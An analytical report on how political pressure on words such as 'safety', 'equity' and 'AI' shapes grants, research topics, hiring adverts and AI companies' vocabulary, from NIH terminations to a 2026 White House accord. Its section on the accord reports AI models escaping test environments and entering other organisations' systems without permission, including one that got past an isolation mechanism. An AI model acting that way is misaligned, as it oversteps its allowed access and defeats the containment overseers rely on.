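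NIH at some point terminated 46.7% of the 2024 awards that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8% of all awards, according to the tracking project Grant Witness. The gap was still 37.8 percentage points after Xie and colleagues adjusted for the number of listed terms, the NIH institute and the type of grant. The adjusted gap was 3.2 points for awards naming Hispanic populations and close to zero for those naming Black populations. In the grants that continued with revised summaries, names for sexual and gender minorities disappeared about as often whether or not they were on the Senate list.

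Xie and colleagues call this "population targeting". If officials object to the people being studied, a scientist can't satisfy them by calling those people something else. However, about a fifth of the awards continued and still named these groups, and by March 2026 Grant Witness listed most of the terminated awards as possibly reinstated.

NIH officials draw a similar distinction. In staff guidance issued in December 2025, NIH (2025) wrote that a grant "can likely be renegotiated" if terms such as "health equity" can be replaced with measurable concepts, for example by proposing to study and reduce a particular health disparity. But NIH warned that renegotiation might not be possible if the grant's "entire premise" depends on such terms. Under its *Updated Terms and Conditions of Award*, the agency can also end grants issued since October 2025 if they no longer serve its goals or priorities,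 regardless of their wording.

### Economists who changed their papers

NIH could demand edits because it controlled the money. It is harder to explain why people would change work that no agency was screening. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, looked for such changes in 28,081 economics papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. They chose working papers because economists post them before journal review, so the release date is close to the time of writing. They used the New York Times's list of 197 flagged terms, compiled from government documents.

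Rohner and colleagues divided American papers into two groups. In one, at least half the authors worked at universities that depended more than the median university on the federal government for their research money. The other group contained the remaining American papers. Let *H* be the share of papers in the more dependent group that used a flagged word about gender, race or the environment in their abstracts, and *L* the same share in the less dependent group. The basic comparison is

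(*H* after − *H* before) − (*L* after − *L* before),

where "after" means 2025 and later. With invented numbers, a fall from 12% to 10% in the first group and a rise from 12% to 12.5% in the second would give −2.5 percentage points. Subtracting the change in the less dependent group removes trends that affected all American economists equally.

The estimated fall was 2.5 percentage points, a substantial change given that about 11% of all the papers used a flagged word in one of these contexts. The p-value was 0.052, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 5% of the time if the policy had made no difference. A simpler version of the comparison gave a fall of 2.7 points and a p-value of 0.025.

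The result depends on reading words in context. Economists use "equity" to mean shares and "bias" to mean statistical error. Rohner and colleagues used a language model to classify the words by meaning, and checked its classifications against the subject codes that authors choose for their own papers. When they counted every flagged word regardless of meaning, the difference between the groups disappeared.

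About half of the fall came from papers whose main research question concerned gender, race or the environment. That suggests some economists moved away from these subjects rather than only rewording their abstracts. But neither half of the estimate is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.14 and p = 0.11), so the even split is uncertain.

Economists writing about the environment may have dropped the listed words and kept the subject. At the more dependent universities, the use of flagged environmental words fell relative to the other group, while the share of papers on the environment hardly moved. The list covers this subject badly, and before 2025 only a quarter of papers on the environment used any flagged environmental word. On gender and race, 85% of papers used a listed word, so it is nearly impossible to tell whether economists avoided the words or the subject.

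Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains the fall better than lost grants do. The government had no direct control over working papers, and fewer than one in five of the American ones acknowledged federal money. The fall remained when Rohner and colleagues excluded those papers, and also when they accounted for universities that had closed diversity offices or announced hiring freezes. Quiet pressure from university managers could also explain the fall, since it wouldn't appear in public records of closures and freezes.

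The evidence is weakest on individual economists. When Rohner and colleagues classified each author by the university where they worked before 2025, the fall was only 1.2 points and could easily have been chance. When they classified each paper by where most of its authors worked, the fall was 2.7 points and statistically significant. Results from the full texts were also mixed, with a decline only among the papers that used flagged words most densely. The study gives fairly good reason to think some economists changed what they wrote, but it does not measure precisely how many.

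It is also difficult to say when such changes began. BMJ Group reported on an analysis of 17,701 new NIH grants in which the rate of diversity-related words halved between October and November 2024, before any formal screening. Applicants could have changed their wording in anticipation of the new administration, but part of the apparent fall may also come from edits made in 2025. Xie and colleagues found that 22.8% of flagged summaries had changed even though NIH issued the awards before the January 2025 inauguration, which implies that someone edited them later.

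### The scientists questioned in 2003

In an earlier case, scientists changed their work even though none of them lost a grant. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That autumn a congressional staffer mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, which a conservative lobby group later said it had compiled. NIH reviewed all the grants, defended them as sound science and cancelled none.

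Two to three years later, Kempner surveyed the scientists responsible for the grants (*The Chilling Effect*, 2008). Of the 162 she contacted, 82 replied, and 51% of those said they had since removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of new applications. One told her, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH project officers often recommended these changes. A few scientists said the officers' advice sometimes went beyond wording, and one described it as a question of "doing a different project".

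Some researchers (24%) changed more than their wording: 7% reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them. Four people changed jobs, including one who left the country and one who left academic research. But about a tenth said they were proud to be on the list, and some became more determined to finish.

These effects are large for a controversy in which nobody lost a grant, but the study covered scientists whom politicians or activists had named individually. Scientists who only read about a word list in the newspaper are probably less frightened. Kempner also warned that her respondents were recalling events from years before and that the study could not prove causation. Selection could have biased the results in either direction, since some scientists were eager to speak and three declined because they feared a subpoena.

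Kempner found uncounted science before the term existed. Once the scientists had removed the obvious words, nobody could search NIH's database to learn whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen.

### Whether "safety" was on the lists

The word "safety" is not on the Senate list, whose nearest entry is "safe space". It is also missing from a list of more than 250 terms that PEN America, a free-expression group, compiled from news reports. PEN describes its list as incomplete, and agencies have not published all the terms they search for. By contrast, the social-harm terms "biased" and "discrimination" are on both lists. The closest official action against the phrase "AI safety" came when NIST removed it, along with "AI fairness", from its partner agreement.

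Neither of the 2026 studies examined AI grants as a group, so they don't show whether any agency ended a grant because it mentioned AI safety. Rohner and colleagues cite a report that NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026. To find out, someone would have to identify the AI safety projects among those grants and establish why each was cancelled or suspended.

An AI safety grant could easily attract attention for words other than "safety". In 2023 and 2024, 38.4% of new NSF awards contained at least one term of the kind NIH later screened for, perhaps often because of the compulsory section on broader impacts. Technical terms could also attract attention. The Senate list includes "systemic" and "victim", and AI researchers write about systemic risk and call a model under attack the victim model. A careful reader would ignore both uses, as the NIH editors usually ignored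 "minority" when it described cells.

The safety project led by UCLA and the University of Illinois was more exposed because its researchers promised to prevent "bias and discrimination". A reviewer who objected to that grant would have been reacting to its work on social harms, and would probably have accepted its work on unexpected failures.

### Why AI could differ

The effect on most technical AI safety work is likely to be smaller than in these cases. NIH made payment depend on deleting DEI language, but no agency is known to have done the same with "safety". The administration also wants much of the safety research. It asked for work on interpretability, control and robustness in its AI strategy, whereas it was trying to end what it regarded as DEI research.

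AI researchers also have better substitutes. A researcher who replaces "safety" with "reliability" can still describe the same experiment in full, whereas a scientist who replaces "Hispanic adults" with "adults" has removed information that readers need and may have changed who enters the trial. AI researchers have more sources of funding, too. An alignment researcher may be able to apply to a company, a philanthropist or the British government. A quarter of Kempner's respondents became more likely to look for funds outside NIH, but nearly all of them had applied to NIH again because they thought only federal grants could pay for large projects.

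Other differences suggest the opposite. Officials never published a list of unwelcome AI safety topics, so applicants have to guess what the objection covers. Someone who hears the vice president mock "safety" might reasonably avoid the word, research on loss of control, or the whole field. NIH staff without an official list made their own from past trouble, and people who guess this way tend to include too much. Although changing direction has drawbacks, AI projects can do it faster than a clinical trial that has already enrolled patients, so drift would appear sooner.

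The new federal vocabulary also makes grants harder to count. NIH (2026) tells visitors to its website that "Super Intelligence" is replacing "Artificial Intelligence" and that they may see both. Anyone who counts grants by searching only for the old phrase will see a decline in late 2026 even if every project continues. Searching for both terms easily corrects that error, but a count of "AI safety" grants is much harder to correct because researchers may have replaced "safety" with "security", "reliability" or "control", or dropped the word entirely.

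### Telling a word from a subject

These cases suggest that removing a word protects the work if officials object to the word, but does not help for long if they object to the subject. An outsider can test which objection applies by comparing projects with the same content and different wording. Reworded projects should keep their funding if officials object to the word, but both kinds should lose it at similar rates if officials object to the subject.

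At NIH, removing a word reliably protected the grant but not necessarily the research. Most of the reviewed edits changed a project's stated aims as well as its name, and NIH then made the new aims binding. An AI researcher who renegotiates a proposal should therefore check whether the experiments and measures of success are still the same.

By this test, officials seem to object to the word "safety" more than to most of the technical work behind it. The strongest evidence is that DARPA invited proposals on goal misgeneralisation and rogue behaviour without using the word. But an invitation is weaker evidence than a grant. If the first AI Forge awards all fund defences against human attackers rather than against models that pursue the wrong goal, it would seem more likely that officials object to the subject itself.

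Changing the wording appears less likely to protect research on bias. British ministers explicitly excluded the subject, and American officials replaced it with "ideological bias". The team studying unequal errors in a benefits system could delete "fairness" and "discrimination" from its proposal and call its goal consistent accuracy across claimants. The proposal might then pass a keyword search, but it would still have to say which groups of claimants the team meant to compare, so an official who objected to such comparisons could still identify it.

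## Whether researchers and job seekers follow a new label

The field could drift without any researcher changing direction. Suppose a funder renames its safety programme and starts asking for work on security. People who already study computer security apply. Those who win grants hire people with similar skills, who then help choose the next projects, and students choose courses that suit the available jobs. After ten years, the field might look quite different.

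Each step could also fail. Researchers may take the new money and keep doing the same research, and an employer may change the label in its job adverts but look for the same people. There is good evidence on the first step, most of it from other sciences, and very little on the later ones.

### What it costs to move a scientist

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. Myers studied competitions in which NIH sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, measured how similar each competition's objectives were to a scientist's earlier work, and looked at who entered. If scientists enter competitions unlike their earlier work only when the sums on offer are unusually large, Myers can infer how much money makes up for the difference. The model also allows for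 scientists considering their likely rivals when they decide whether to enter.

Writing for general readers in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million for a project 30% different from earlier work, much more than NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. ACSH, an American advocacy group on science and health, illustrates a change of that size with a vaccine researcher who keeps the same laboratory animal and approach but switches to a different virus. An earlier version of the estimate, in the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), was an extra $1 million a year for a change that Myers called "qualitatively small".

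Researchers' decisions to apply to a competition depended far more on its similarity to their past work than on money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also tested whether the grants changed what the winners did. Winners tend to be better scientists to begin with, so Myers compared people whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's objectives. Both effects faded after four to five years.

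These results suggest that funders who change only their wording won't persuade many people to change subject. A researcher who looks for hidden goals in language models can call the work "security" without changing any experiments, so they need no extra money to adopt the label. Someone who studies biased lending would have to take up a very different subject, and the new label comes with no money for the switch.

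But a small change in a call's objectives can still alter whose work fits it best. If a call now suits people who break into computer systems for a living better than people who prove that robots are safe, many more of the first group will apply. The funded research would then change even though no individual researcher had switched topics.

A large new programme could move more people, but only if the individual grants are large too. The first AI Forge awards are capped at $1.5 million, well under half of what Myers's scientists would expect for a 30% change, so the programme will probably attract mostly people who already work on something similar. The comparison is rough because Myers studied biomedical scientists, and an AI researcher who changes topic may need new code and computing time but no new laboratory. The funding needed to get an AI researcher to switch is therefore probably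 lower, but nobody seems to have estimated it.

However, Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and their work may more than offset the extra cost to the funder. The switching costs also apply to people who have already specialised. A first-year doctoral student has much less to abandon, so if a new label does change a field, the change should appear first in hiring and training.

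### Old work in a funder's terms

Sociologists of science have long known that applicants describe their work in whatever terms a funder likes. Jane Calvert studied 49 researchers and policymakers in the United States and Britain and found that "basic research" had so many meanings that people could choose one to suit the situation. According to Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (2006), scientists could make their work look more applied for a funder who wanted results, or call it basic to avoid demands for them.

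Officials also relabelled research. Calvert heard that they had moved nuclear fusion from "applied" to "basic" because a working power station was so far off, and a basic programme would face less pressure to deliver one. Anderson recounts in *When Big Science Fails To Deliver, Researchers Invent New Strategies* that the head of Princeton's fusion laboratory used the same argument in the early 1980s, when falling oil prices threatened his funding and he began promoting the programme as good basic research.

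"Safety" and "security" are flexible in the same way, which favours the view that new labels do little to change research. *Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel's review of this literature, confirms that "window dressing", or describing research in terms that suit a funder, plays an important role in winning grants. Researchers also "bootleg", using money from an existing grant to start work that the grant doesn't cover. An alignment researcher could describe their work as security research to win a grant, or use an existing security grant to start alignment work outside its terms.

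Still, Gläser and Laudel conclude that funders' priorities affect what people study. Researchers who anticipate the judgement of funders and reviewers move towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists in Australia and Germany and found that adapting to funders had affected the content of their research, including its quality. The economists who apparently avoided flagged words also seem to have changed some of their research topics.

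Whether researchers change their work or only its label may depend on what other money they have. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 comparison of Dutch and Canadian scientists whose governments had launched programmes in priority fields. The Canadians used the programmes as another source of money for research they were already doing, while the Dutch used them to expand in the directions their government wanted. The Dutch had more money without conditions attached, so they could afford to add new research. The Canadians needed every grant to keep their existing research going.

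By that logic, relabelling should be most common where budgets are tight, though it may not last. A 2014 study found that Dutch universities had since lost their spare money, and that without it, state priorities could eliminate fields outside them.

A government's conditions affect research more when researchers cannot avoid them, as work on human embryonic stem cells shows. In 2001 the Bush administration refused federal money for work on new cell lines but did not restrict other funding. American research in the field declined until 2003 and then recovered, thanks to elite universities with private money and to foreign collaborators. French law applied regardless of who funded the work, and permitted only research likely to bring "significant therapeutic advances". French scientists did less of this research than their British colleagues, and their work tended to address particular diseases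 rather than fundamental questions.

AI safety researchers are in a situation closer to that of the Americans, since they can also look for other funders. But the Americans who recovered were at elite universities, and a researcher at a smaller one may find it much harder to replace a federal grant.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews in which scientists describe their own behaviour. Gläser and Laudel say that little is known about how grants affect the content of research, and even less about the people who fail to win one. The evidence therefore supports the claim that relabelling is common, but it can't show how much of a renamed field is relabelled work.

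### What the British adverts ask for

The few surviving job adverts from before and after February 2025 don't show the British institute seeking more security skills and fewer safety skills. A drift towards security should have produced that change.

The AI Safety Institute sought security expertise from the start. In January 2024 it was looking for someone to lead its work on safeguards "at the intersection of ML and security", as well as leaders for its teams on cyber misuse and loss of control. That June, eight months before it was renamed, it advertised for a *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2024) with experience in machine learning, AI, "AI security, or computer security" and curiosity about the technology's security implications.

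The AI Security Institute kept asking for safety skills after its name changed. *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, an advert for its safeguards team from soon after the change, lists "AI safety research knowledge" among the required experience. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert with a June 2026 deadline, asks for expertise in "technical AI safety", such as interpretability or alignment evaluations. It counts training through MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, in a candidate's favour. The institute says it pays more than the usual civil service rates for this post because the work needs expertise in "frontier AI safety".

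In 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, introduced itself to job applicants as the first state-backed organisation focused on "advancing AI safety for the public interest". Its later job advert, *Research Scientist, AISI*, has nearly the same sentence with "security" in place of "safety", and lists loss of control and large-scale social disruption among the risks the institute works on.

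The adverts also reflect the narrower remit. The June 2024 advert included "unequal outcomes" among the effects on society that staff would evaluate. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* describes a team called Societal Resilience that studies "high-impact societal risks". The second description gives an economist or sociologist who works on discrimination less reason to think the job is meant for them.

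Clearance requirements vary by post. Recruits for the June 2026 job on the model transparency team need a criminal record check and the government's baseline clearance. The institute strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, but says it may be able to hire applicants of any nationality. By contrast, AISI's *Research Scientist*, a post on chemical and biological risks, is open only to people who could pass developed vetting, the highest common level, which in practice means mostly British citizens. That advert is undated and the institute kept its initials when it was renamed, so the post could have been advertised before or after the change. For another biology post, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a September 2026 deadline, existing high-level clearance is desirable.

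A unit created for security work recruits differently from the AI Security Institute's alignment and transparency teams. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute advertised a job in its Offensive Security Unit, which is part of the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research. The Turing wanted cybersecurity experience, treated deep knowledge of machine learning as optional, and required candidates to be eligible for developed vetting (DV), a high level of UK security clearance. If the AI Security Institute's adverts for those two teams started to look like this one, that would be a fairly clear sign that it was drifting toward security work.

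### What the American adverts ask for

The language of the American adverts changed more. In October 2024, NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024) called the post "AI Safety Program and Policy Analyst". NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job*, from January 2025, described a post working on "AI safety challenges" and helping to write best practices for AI safety. But even then, not every advert used the word outside the institute's name. NIST's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) opens its list of duties with the "functionality, capability, and trustworthiness" of AI.

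The opening summaries of five adverts from the renamed centre don't use "safety" at all:

- CAISI's Agent Security team wanted people to study vulnerabilities and robustness, and to write security guidelines for AI agents.
- The Frontier Assessment team at CAISI wanted someone to track "strategic competition" and threats to national security, assess economically important capabilities and follow the spread of AI.
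- For its Applied Systems team, CAISI sought a researcher to analyse AI in real-world settings.
- A cyber expert at CAISI would bring "national security context" to tests of models' hacking abilities.
- A biology specialist at CAISI would run national security evaluations of biological models.

A commercial job site inadvertently brought back the language of safety when it listed NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026). The site's own summary says the work will make AI "safer and more reliable".

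The old institute might have advertised much of this work, and a robustness researcher or a biologist could have applied in either period. The Frontier Assessment post is the exception, because someone could spend a year tracking economic capabilities and the spread of AI without studying any harms. But the post closely follows the duties Lutnick announced, which include comparing American and foreign systems. It shows that the narrower remit has affected hiring, but not that hiring has drifted beyond what the remit required.

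The people hired for these jobs may later cause the research to drift. A cyber expert who knows how foreign intelligence services work will tend to propose projects about them. The centre can also hire other kinds of people. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join as federal staff, guest researchers or partners from non-profit organisations and help carry out the AI Action Plan, which includes interpretability and control.

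Citizenship tells us nothing about the effect of the name, since the January 2025 advert already required it.

### The missing counts

Fewer than twenty adverts can't establish a trend. They come from different teams, some are available only as copies on job sites, and a model transparency team would ask for interpretability skills whatever the institute was called. There appears to be no published count of AI safety and security jobs over this period, either at the two institutes or across the job market.

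There is also no systematic record of where departing staff went. The press covered the directors who left the American centre, but a director's dismissal is very little evidence of whether ordinary researchers moved to companies, universities or security agencies. The adverts also do not show who applied. If safety researchers stopped applying to a body with "security" in its name, its adverts could stay the same for years while its staff changed.

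A proper test would require collecting every job advert from both institutes since 2023, recording the skills and clearance each one required, and comparing the changes with those at an institute that kept "Safety" in its name, such as Canada's. It would also require finding each researcher's previous and next employers. Much of that information is probably on public career profiles, so the work would be tedious but possible.

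### Students and newcomers

A new label could influence students most easily, and in 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) renamed a programme aimed at them from CyberCorps to CyberAICorps. The programme has trained cybersecurity specialists since 2001, with scholarships that students repay through government service. NSF plans to support up to 25 projects a year, with up to $2.5 million for a university that runs scholarships and up to $500,000 for one that develops new ways of teaching.

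The programme is a security programme that has expanded into AI. It never had "safety" in its name, so it hasn't retreated from the word. When NSF announced the first awards in July 2026, it said students would learn to use AI for cybersecurity, for example to detect threats and investigate attacks, and to build AI systems that can withstand cyber threats. Both involve an attacker, so a student who wants to know why a model pursues the wrong goal when nobody is attacking it would have to learn that elsewhere.

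This is probably the best existing route to drift from safety to AI security, because it pays people before they specialise and sends them into government, where some will eventually set priorities. But it is too early to see any effect, since a student who began a two-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2028. Even then, a rise in AI security graduates would show that the funding had attracted students, but showing that it had drawn them away from safety would require evidence about what they would otherwise have studied.

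Newcomers to AI security may also find that the field covers more than they expect, and could end up doing safety research under the "security" label. Gekker and colleagues wrote their list of priorities partly for people looking to enter AI security. One of the ten most important is to design mechanisms that provably prevent "dangerous or unaligned AI actions", which many safety researchers would recognise as their own subject. The report's contributors include someone who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and a co-founder of a start-up that sells tools for detecting misaligned AI agents.

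The same list recommends vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. If employers widely adopt vetting, it could restrict who can do the work more than any change in the skills they ask for, particularly in a field with so many foreign researchers.

### A think tank changes its name for AI

Organisations sometimes adopt official terms that they have no duty to use. On 2 November 2026, about five weeks after Executive Order 14434 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington, renamed its AI policy programme Super Intelligence Policy. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, the programme's director, Hammond, justifies the change by the technology's progress and doesn't mention the order. But he compares the new name to "the Gulf of America", another of Trump's new names, so he almost certainly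 knew where the phrase came from.

FAI adopted the government's phrase but rejected the order's broad meaning. Hammond reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed systems that exceed human experts in several respects, and recommends that this and future administrations do the same. He also offers readers a browser extension, presumably as a joke, that replaces "AI" with "SI" on every web page they visit. This contradicts his recommendation, because it applies the term even to systems such as spam filters.

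FAI's research does not seem to have changed. Hammond illustrates the new field with FAI's recent publications on humanoid robots, cyberattacks, encryption and AI agents with "secret loyalties", which FAI presumably produced under the old name. An article that FAI published the next day was still tagged "artificial intelligence". FAI also replaced "AI" rather than "safety", so its example is weak evidence that other organisations will drop "safety" because the government has.

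## How AI companies use the word "safety"

Companies are a useful check on the claim that the whole field gave up the word "safety", because no executive order tells them what to call their research. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used the word far more often in 2024 than in any earlier year. In September 2026, six companies signed a safety agreement with the administration that had removed the word from its own institute's name. It is much harder to tell whether the companies' safety work grew or shrank along with their use of the word.

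### A decade of OpenAI's publications

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and 180 research publications. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, treating "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, and counted each concept by year. They also read the documents that used any form of the word "ethics" to see what OpenAI meant by it.

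The table gives some of their counts for the website.

| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

These are raw totals, so they may have grown partly because OpenAI published more. Comparing words within the same year avoids that problem. OpenAI used "safety" about as often as "alignment" in 2022 and 17 times as often in 2024. But it used "safety" six times as often as "risk" in 2019 and less than twice as often in 2024. It also used "safety" about a fifth less per month in the first seven months of 2025 than in 2024, though still well above the 2023 rate. The data end five months after the British renaming, which is too early to show whether OpenAI followed the governments.

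Word counts also combine different meanings of the same word. "Policy" peaked in 2017 because of its use in reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by reward, where it means the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Some of the 2019 mentions of "safety" come from Safety Gym, a set of training environments that OpenAI released that year. Later, "safety" appeared more often in phrases about procedure, such as "safety incident" and "safety testing".

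Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety and alignment. They used software to group phrases from OpenAI's website and research publications by meaning and map the groups. On the website, the groups for reliability, governance, security and transparency overlapped, with safety at the centre, but several of these subjects stayed separate in the publications. OpenAI was therefore treating security as part of safety at about the time the British government did the reverse.

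The evidence that "safety" displaced "ethics" is weaker. OpenAI had rarely used "ethics" on its website, and its seven mentions in 2024 were the most in any year. Only 16 of the 424 articles contain the word. The article that uses it most announces a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included "Ethics". The website's "Ethics & Safety" label is better evidence. OpenAI had put it on 52 research articles, but only seven of them mention ethics in the text, and most are not about fairness.

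Wilfley and colleagues also accuse OpenAI of "ethics washing", or using ethical language to help its reputation without accepting any constraint. Their data can't establish that, because they didn't compare OpenAI's statements with its staffing, spending or release decisions. They recommend that later researchers make that comparison.

### "Safely" in the mission statement

The best-known evidence that OpenAI retreated from the word "safety" is a change to the mission statement in its non-profit parent's tax filings. In its filing for 2023, the parent described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

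OpenAI did make the deletion, but the new sentence nearly matches one in its 2018 charter, which also has a section on long-term safety. Whoever filled in the form may have copied that better-known version. The other deletion seems at least as important, since OpenAI was then restructuring to give investors a more ordinary stake. A mission line on a tax form doesn't determine staffing or budgets, and in the year the form covers, OpenAI used "safety" on its website more often than in any previous year.

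### Preparedness, responsibility and resilience

Company teams and policies have had many names, and the names are a poor guide to what happened to the work.

OpenAI uses "preparedness" for its work on catastrophic risks and for the framework it uses to decide which models need extra safeguards. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it kept the name but removed persuasion from the categories of risk it tracks, saying it would handle persuasion through its other rules. OpenAI's use of "safety" peaked in 2024. In May of that year, it dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, after both of the team's leaders left. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

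In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, pledged $25 billion to two causes, health and "AI resilience". It compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The foundation didn't say how it would divide the money, so the pledge alone doesn't show how much will go to AI. The resilience money may not fund any alignment work, since helping society withstand dangerous AI is different from making AI less dangerous.

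At the other large developers, too, words and commitments often changed separately:

- Google DeepMind kept the title Frontier Safety Framework and widened the policy in 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and models that resist being shut down. Google, its parent, had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance that February, citing global competition and the need for democracies to lead.
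- Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of its members to product work, saying they would continue to support responsible development. Its 2025 risk policy is called the Frontier AI Framework and concentrates on cyber, chemical and biological threats.
- Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI and said that its overall investment in the subject was growing.
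- Anthropic still has a Responsible Scaling Policy, but in 2026 it removed the promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors carried on.

None of these companies publishes regular figures for safety staff or spending, so outsiders can't check Meta's and Microsoft's claims that the work continued elsewhere.

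Research can also change direction without changing its name. Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift in interpretability research at Google DeepMind, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to a more "pragmatic" approach. They attribute it partly to studies in which sparse autoencoders, a popular method, did worse on practical tasks than much simpler linear probes. They also think that commercial and national competition rewards quick tests over a deep understanding of models. Anthropic, however, continued the more ambitious research.

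### The accord of September 2026

The word "safety" became prominent again after AI models attacked systems they were not authorised to access. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

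In the middle of that month, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a joint safety body. It could set common standards and let competitors coordinate so that none had to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed requiring more evaluations, interpretability tests and audits as models became more capable. The three companies and Microsoft had already founded a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. It also promised to promote safe development.

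On 29 September, the day Donald Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence", he and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino lists four layers of controls that companies developing the most advanced models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
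2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer is surprisingly broad for this administration. It names alignment and covers models acting against their developers' intentions, neither of which appears in the federal AI centre's written duties. But none of the four layers concerns bias or discrimination. When the word "safety" returned in September, it meant safety in the narrow sense plus misuse, roughly what the British institute kept when it dropped the word.

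The accord created no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might later make sense. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) noted that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave a commercial reason for using the word, saying that "safety is how trust is earned".

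Many of the promises described things the companies already did. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that leading developers already had safeguards like those in the first layer, and that these sometimes failed. In one case, the OpenAI model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. To the extent that the accord gave existing practices a new title, it was also a relabelling, this time one that adopted the word "safety".

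Experts disagreed about whether voluntary promises could be enough. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quoted two computer scientists at the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust the companies' intentions so much when hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and an end to the race that he thinks drives unsafe decisions.

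Pascal's objection is the most serious, because an auditor can't do much about competitive pressure if a company is free to ignore the audit. Still, under the accord, critics should be able to check within a year or so whether each company has appointed an auditor and an independent board committee, and whether the auditor or the committee has ever delayed a model.

### Microsoft asks for rules

Microsoft did not sign the accord, but two weeks later its president, Brad Smith, called for more than the accord required. He said in Dublin on 13 October that companies needed to do more and that the public had to have confidence in the standards, according to AFP's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

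*Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules* (Sunil, 2026) reported that Smith wanted companies to notify victims when rogue AI agents breached their systems, file mandatory incident reports, and build an "emergency brake" for halting harmful activity. He complained that washing machines and cartons of milk face more safety rules than AI does. His use of "safety" is close to the engineering sense that Khlaaf and Myers West want to restore.

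Smith also said Britain was well placed to lead on regulation because of its AI Security Institute. He evidently thought an organisation could do safety work without "Safety" in its name. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the same programme in terms of security, writing that developers must "assume a model is compromised" and contain it from the start.

On 8 December Smith published a long essay on the subject. He asked for a law requiring safety tests of the most advanced models (Reuters, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI*, 2026) and for "legal limits" on the most dangerous capabilities (Associated Press, *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails*, 2026). In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* (2026), Endicott accused the company of double standards and of trying to hold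 back smaller rivals. JD Vance had raised the same suspicion in Paris about incumbents.

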